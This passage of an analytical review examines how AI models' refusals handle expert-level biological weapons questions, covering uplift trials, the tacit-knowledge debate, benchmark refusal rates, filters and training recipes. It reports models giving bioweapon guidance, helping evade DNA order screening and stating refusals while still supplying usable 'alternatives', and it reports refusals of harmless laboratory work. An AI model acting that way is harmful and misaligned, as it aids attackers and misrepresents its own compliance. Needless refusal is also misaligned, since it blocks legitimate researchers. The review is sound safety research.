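Anthropic ran several trials with such a control group. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A 2023 experiment at RAND, a US research organisation, used a similar design and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without language models.

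The participants in Anthropic's trials worked on an overt weapons task, which refusal training is meant to stop. But they used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so the trials measure what the model could contribute if it did not refuse. They don't test how well the safeguards work. Anthropic published charts of the scores, but not the participants' conversations with Claude.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned released models themselves for the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They held long technical dialogues with three models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about how to recover a live virus from commercially made DNA. They judged the guidance from all three to be accurate.

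This comes closer than Anthropic's trials to testing whether refusals cover expert-level queries, because the models were publicly available and the questions were specialised. However, RAND's summary describes successful guidance and gives no refusal rate. A fuller test would also give the same models a blunt request for the same help. If they refused that request but answered the technical one, the difference could be more clearly attributed to the change in wording or detail. All three models also predate the filter that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.

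Government testing is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic mentions voluntary pre-release testing of its models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but does not describe the questions, the safeguards or the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that assessors keep key evidence about biological weapons confidential to prevent misuse, and that the law often prohibits testing. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means that the people most likely to have asked a fully protected system hazardous expert-level questions may be unable to publish the results.

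The published human studies therefore haven't tested ordinary safeguards with people pursuing a clearly hazardous goal. Anthropic's planning trials used overtly harmful tasks but removed the safeguards, while Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on but used dual-use questions. A study that combined the two conditions would need to record every refusal and maintain tight security, and it might not be possible to publish the details.

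### Can written guidance replace hands-on skill?

How much harm a refusal prevents depends partly on whether someone could act on the model's answer alone. Many assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If so, even a complete written answer would leave a novice far from success.

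Brent and McKelvey argue that nobody should rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, explains their reasoning in more detail. They divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, such as choosing between methods or dealing with unexpected problems, and argue that a model can describe each of these in words, and that knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words.

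Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who built a bomb using information from the internet. He had to adapt instructions to his circumstances and solve problems as they arose, and he wrote down what he learned for others. They claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory procedures scientists use with animal viruses. From this case and the dialogues, they conclude that safety assessments underestimate the risk.

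The example shows that one determined person learned a difficult technical process without a teacher, but it can't show how often that happens, because people who tried and gave up seldom leave a record. It also comes from chemistry, whose practical problems may differ from those of keeping cells and viruses alive. The two researchers judged the models' instructions by reading them, which doesn't establish that a novice could carry them out.

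Others think the barrier is real. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that laboratory skills depend on muscle memory and sense memory, and that people learn them from mentors rather than from reading. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is roughly what people could write down but haven't, "somatic" knowledge is bodily skill, and "communal" knowledge comes from belonging to a group of practitioners. The paper treats all three as expertise that written instructions can't fully replace, and cites historical research that found tacit knowledge to be a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

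The two sides partly disagree about what counts as tacit knowledge. A model trained on enough laboratory manuals and online discussions could supply much of the "weak" kind, and according to a paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard, models can already substitute for some previously tacit knowledge. Text alone seems less likely to supply a steady hand. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to find out which kind of missing knowledge stops people in practice.

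The evidence from laboratory studies doesn't clearly favour either side. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people attempt laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think. The group was very small and the procedures were simple.

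In Hong and colleagues' much larger trial, experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. The tasks that most people failed were DNA assembly and virus production. In DNA assembly at least, the models' mistakes were in written information such as sequences, which better models could correct without anyone improving their manual skills. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone perform a procedure teaches something that text does not.

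Written knowledge can add to the risk even if materials or equipment are the main obstacle. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the WMDP questions, argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing could reduce both obstacles in future, and that some kinds of knowledge help people obtain materials and equipment. It adds that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm of an attack even if other obstacles remain.

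The dispute affects which questions a model would need to refuse. If written advice can replace a mentor, some of the most useful help for an attacker would be troubleshooting, such as explaining why a culture died or what to change after a failed step. Such questions contain few of the surface cues found in blunt requests, and scientists ask them every day about harmless work. To block them, a developer would have to recognise the hazardous project behind the question or accept a great deal of over-refusal. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, answering these questions would do less harm, and refusing them would mostly inconvenience people doing legitimate research.

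## Deployed models compared: what raised refusal of expert questions

Several developers' newer models refuse far more expert biology questions than their older ones. Comparing models from the same company can help to explain why, because they probably share much of their training. These comparisons are natural experiments that nobody controlled, so the models may differ in other ways too. Most of the comparisons come from BioTIER, the benchmark written by biologists on which refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

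### Two Claude models from one release

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025. Marshall and colleagues tested both on the same day in April 2026, with the same reasoning budget. Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of the hazardous prompts and Opus 4 refused just over 90%.

The main known difference between the models' protections is a filter run by the provider. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone with basic scientific training develop a weapon, so it released the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These include the real-time filter, which Anthropic was still applying only to the Opus 4 family in September 2025.

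The scores of later models also point to a filter. Marshall and colleagues report what share of each model's answered prompts came from the theme that most models failed to refuse, and one can calculate the totals from those shares. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each answered 38 of the 398 hazardous prompts, Opus 4.5 answered 37, and Sonnet 4 answered 301. If four models had each learned to refuse separately, they would be unlikely to score within one prompt of each other. A shared filter would easily explain the similar scores, but very similar refusal training might too, and the models may not have answered the same prompts.

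ABC-Bench shows the same split: Opus 4 usually refused the task about getting past DNA order checks, and Sonnet 4 never did.

Sonnet 4 may therefore roughly show what Anthropic's refusal training alone achieved in 2025. It had the lowest violation rate of any model on SoSBench, whose prompts are mostly less specialised, but it answered most of the hazardous prompts on BioTIER. These results would fit with its refusals carrying over poorly to specialist questions. But the two benchmarks count refusals differently, and BioTIER includes dual-use questions that Anthropic may have been willing to let a less capable model answer.

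### From one generation to the next

Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, and its Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54%. A filter is less likely to explain this increase, because when Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, in May 2026, none of its refusals came from the programming interface. The model itself apparently wrote all of them.

Google had reason to make the newer models more cautious. According to Marshall and colleagues' summary of its safety reports, Gemini 3 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for weapons-related abilities, and Google added precautionary protections to both 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. These could have included new refusal data, but hidden instructions or a better understanding of which questions are dangerous could also have raised the refusal rate. The jump shows that a model can learn to refuse many more expert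 questions, but it doesn't show whether blunt examples were enough to teach it.

Refusal rates rose similarly for OpenAI's models, from about 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to about 47–73% in the GPT-5 series. Two earlier reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had already reached 73.1% and 72.4%. That fits the idea that a model refuses more expert questions if it first works out what they could be used for. But o3-mini also reasons before answering, and it refused fewer than half of the questions.

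Differences in knowledge don't explain the refusal rates within the GPT-5 family either. If refusals depended mainly on recognising the hazard, the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, should have refused least often. It refused 59.6% of the hazardous prompts, compared with 46.9% for the larger GPT-5 mini and 73.4% for the full model.

### The same model in May and July

Marshall and colleagues ran four of the models again on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and the same grading.

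| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |

These changes are too large to be chance, since each model answered every prompt ten times and the results for Opus 4.8 show that the measurement can be steady.

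Refusal training probably explains little of the increase in Gemini's refusals. Almost all of its refusals in July were blocks by the programming interface, and SecureBio, where Marshall and colleagues work, attributes the increase to these new blocks. Google could have added them without retraining the model, which may itself have been no more likely to refuse in July than in May.

The falls are harder to explain. OpenAI and xAI could have retrained their models, loosened a filter, changed the system message that accompanies every conversation, or released an updated model under the old name. The system message alone can matter, since Palmyra scored higher on safety with one.

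Each model's shift was spread across many topics and was mostly in one direction. A change to a general setting, such as how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, would be more likely to produce that pattern than new refusal data on a particular hazard. General retraining could also produce it.

A published refusal rate for a commercial model therefore needs to include the date of testing. If the rate moves by 15 points in seven weeks for reasons the developer hasn't explained, it also can't be used to measure the effect of training.

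### A frontier model with the filter switched off

In April 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the API's biology filter disabled. Outsiders rarely see what a frontier model refuses without such a filter.

The newer of the two versions refused fewer of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4 did with its filter on, and answered a similar share of the harmless ones. It refused 0.1% of questions on SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens, compared with 35% for GPT-5.4, and 4.9% of a set of very advanced biology questions, compared with about 16%. Some of these gaps may come from differences between the models, but a filter would explain them well. SecureBio draws no firm conclusion about how the released product would behave.

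The model did refuse other specialist work, with high refusal rates in most of the nine tasks in a dual-use protein-design workflow. Its replies often objected to the task's harmful use, so it may have been reacting to a stated purpose, which ordinary troubleshooting questions lack. Three biologists who spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions found that both consistently recognised high-risk requests and usually kept their answers conceptual, though a harmless-sounding purpose sometimes weakened their refusals.

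OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards answers that stay at the level of concepts, and it seems to have little effect on whether models answer harmless questions. Most GPT-5 models answered at least 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. But a partial answer can contain too much and still count as a success when only refusal rates are measured. In one protein-design task, every run of the pre-release GPT-5.5 stated a refusal, yet some runs then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. The model wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at getting past DNA order checks, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

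SecureBio thinks high-level answers probably limit the help novices get, but may still be useful to experienced scientists, who can supply the missing detail themselves. Safe partial answers may therefore be least effective as a safeguard against the people most able to write an expert-level query.

xAI's Grok 4.6 also seems to refuse mostly by itself. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that nearly all its refusals on BioSecBench-Refusal came from the model. It was also the only model LatchBio tested that both refused more than half of the hidden hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks. In one case, it noticed that an attached file contradicted the innocent explanation in the request. Most earlier systems had refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so this is a real improvement, and it suggests that a model can judge a technical request by its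 content.

However, "more than half" is a low threshold, and the post gives no exact rates. It also says that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did worse, but doesn't explain what xAI changed. LatchBio helped create the benchmark, and nobody else has published a check of the result.

### Models that anyone can download

A filter is least likely to explain the results of open-weight models. Among those Marshall and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate on the hazardous prompts, at 47.1%. The smaller GPT-oss 20B refused 37.1%, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.6%.

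A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filter, and Marshall and colleagues do not say who hosted these models. Some of the refusals behind GPT-oss 120B's high score could therefore be blocks by a host's filter. DeepSeek-V3.1's own refusal rate can't have been higher than the measured 5.6%, which already includes any such blocks.

Two newer models refused more of the same 398 prompts than GPT-oss 120B in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Reflection AI's Beam 64.6% and GPT-oss 120B 61.3%. None of the other ten open models refused more than 35.9%.

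GPT-oss 120B thus scored 14 points higher in Reflection AI's tests than in Marshall and colleagues' tests, even though its weights had presumably not changed. Reflection AI used different grading models, including GPT-oss 120B itself, and ran each prompt three times instead of ten. Sampling settings and hosting may have differed too. Comparisons between the two sets of results should allow for a gap of at least this size. The July re-runs don't have this problem, because Marshall and colleagues kept their grading the same.

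Even with that allowance, Muse Glimmer and Beam show that developers can release a model that refuses most hazardous expert questions without relying on a filter. Beam got 61% of the questions right on SecureBio's pathogen test, with no credit given for partly correct answers. That was the highest score of the 13 open models, so ignorance doesn't explain its refusals.

Open models also limit what any one company's refusals can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 answers so many of BioTIER's hazardous prompts that adding five more permissive models raised the number answered only from 379 to 388. In the July re-runs, about 60% of the prompts got an answer from at least one of the four commercial models. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, but a user with access to the other three could get the same answers without it.

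### A disclosed training recipe

Reflection AI describes Beam's refusal training in more detail than most developers do. The training combined more varied data with reasoning over a written policy, two of the measures that could help with expert questions.

The data covered every kind of harm in the company's policy, with direct requests, disguised requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. People employed by outside suppliers wrote some of the prompts, and others were synthetic. In each round, the team trained a model, searched for prompts that made it give harmful help or refuse needlessly, and added those prompts to the next round's data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the supervised data for a separate version of the model, which the team trained for safety and alignment.

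To produce the target answers, Reflection AI gave a model the written policy and had it reason about each request several times. A judging model discarded attempts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so it no longer recited the policy. Beam's safety version trained on the results without seeing the policy, so it had to learn to apply the principles from memory. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

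The reinforcement learning used five harmful tasks for every harmless one and made the model more cautious with both. In the company's own conversation tests, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. The team then merged the safety version with a version trained for ability, which cut refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the released model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than the version after supervised training and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

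Model size had a larger effect on over-refusal. In an early experiment with the same data and recipe, increasing the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters reduced over-refusal by a relative 48.7% and success on harmful requests by 3.1%. This suggests that larger models learn finer distinctions from the same examples, so results from 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for frontier models.

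The remaining over-refusal varies by test. Beam answered 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless biology prompts but only 81.5% of the harmless requests in Reflection AI's broader test.

Reflection AI does not report how much the policy reasoning alone contributed. It also does not report how technical the biology examples were, so outsiders can't tell whether BioTIER's questions were a new kind of request for Beam. Any model released after BioTIER may also have been trained on its prompts, since developers can request access to them. Marshall and colleagues withheld some prompts to help them detect this.

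Beam refused most of BioTIER's hazardous questions but none of its attempts at the ABC-Bench task about getting past DNA order checks, which suggests a limit to carry-over. Its safety training included tasks with tools, but those covered hidden malicious instructions and dangerous actions, not technical assignments with no stated purpose. GPT-5.4, with its filter on, refused every attempt at the same task, though the comparison isn't exact because Reflection AI counted only explicit refusals.

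### What the extra refusals cost

The most cautious models on BioTIER also refused harmless questions most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the 144 harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while Anthropic's other strict models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

Most of these 33 mistakes were on questions close to the hazardous topics. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts that the benchmark places near the boundary (38%). It also usually refused 10 of the 84 harmless prompts on ordinary subjects (12%), including three of the six on protein engineering.

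Harmless questions were refused more often in a test of routine laboratory work. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions in SecureBio's molecular biology test, according to SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment. The test covers everyday techniques such as growing modified bacteria and detecting proteins. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than these questions, so they may understate how often a working scientist would be refused.

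Refusing hazardous prompts doesn't always mean refusing this many harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on hazardous prompts between May and July, but the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many hazardous prompts as Opus 4.7 and answered noticeably more of the harmless ones. None of these figures separates the effect of Anthropic's filter from that of its models' training, and Anthropic's 2025 post on biological risk doesn't give a false alarm rate.

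### What real users have received

Hundreds of people have asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since summer 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that specialists in biology and terrorism read some of the conversations and judged the information "dangerously accurate". OpenAI suspended the accounts. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* quotes a spokesperson who said the company's safeguards had become "significantly stronger".

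These accounts show that serious failures happened, but they don't include the number of requests ChatGPT refused, so they give no refusal rate. They also include little of the users' wording. If people with little training got detailed answers to plainly worded questions, then poor carry-over to expert language can't be the whole problem. Some of the failures may also reflect a choice by executives, who reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, in case they blocked health researchers.

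A New York Times investigation relied on conversations that scientists shared. One scientist asked Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. It returned about 8,000 words, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The scientist apparently made the request quite openly, so specialist vocabulary probably doesn't explain the failure to refuse. The failure looks more like the one Li and colleagues measured, in which models refused less often when they ran inside research agents.

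Scientists who want to warn the public will naturally share the conversations that alarmed them, so this collection can't show how often models fail either. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, a claim that refusal rates can't confirm or refute.

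Safeguards on deployed models can also block legitimate experts. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions did this to researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

### Access for vetted scientists

The wording of a request can't prove who sent it, so with vetted access, the provider checks outside the conversation who the user is and relaxes the restrictions for approved people.

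Marshall and colleagues would give verified scientists with institutional oversight access to BioTIER's dual-use research topics. They would deny almost everyone access to the highest-risk topics and have developers remove that material from pretraining data. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT geneticist who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* that companies should go further and restrict a broader range of biology to approved users.

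Such a scheme would let a developer refuse more expert questions from the general public with less disruption to research. It has no published results yet. Marshall and colleagues say nobody has systematically used this kind of verification for AI and biosecurity, and they expect trouble with shared credentials, impersonation and differing standards of oversight. A provider can confirm where someone works more easily than what they intend. The scheme also requires the provider to control access to the model, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights.
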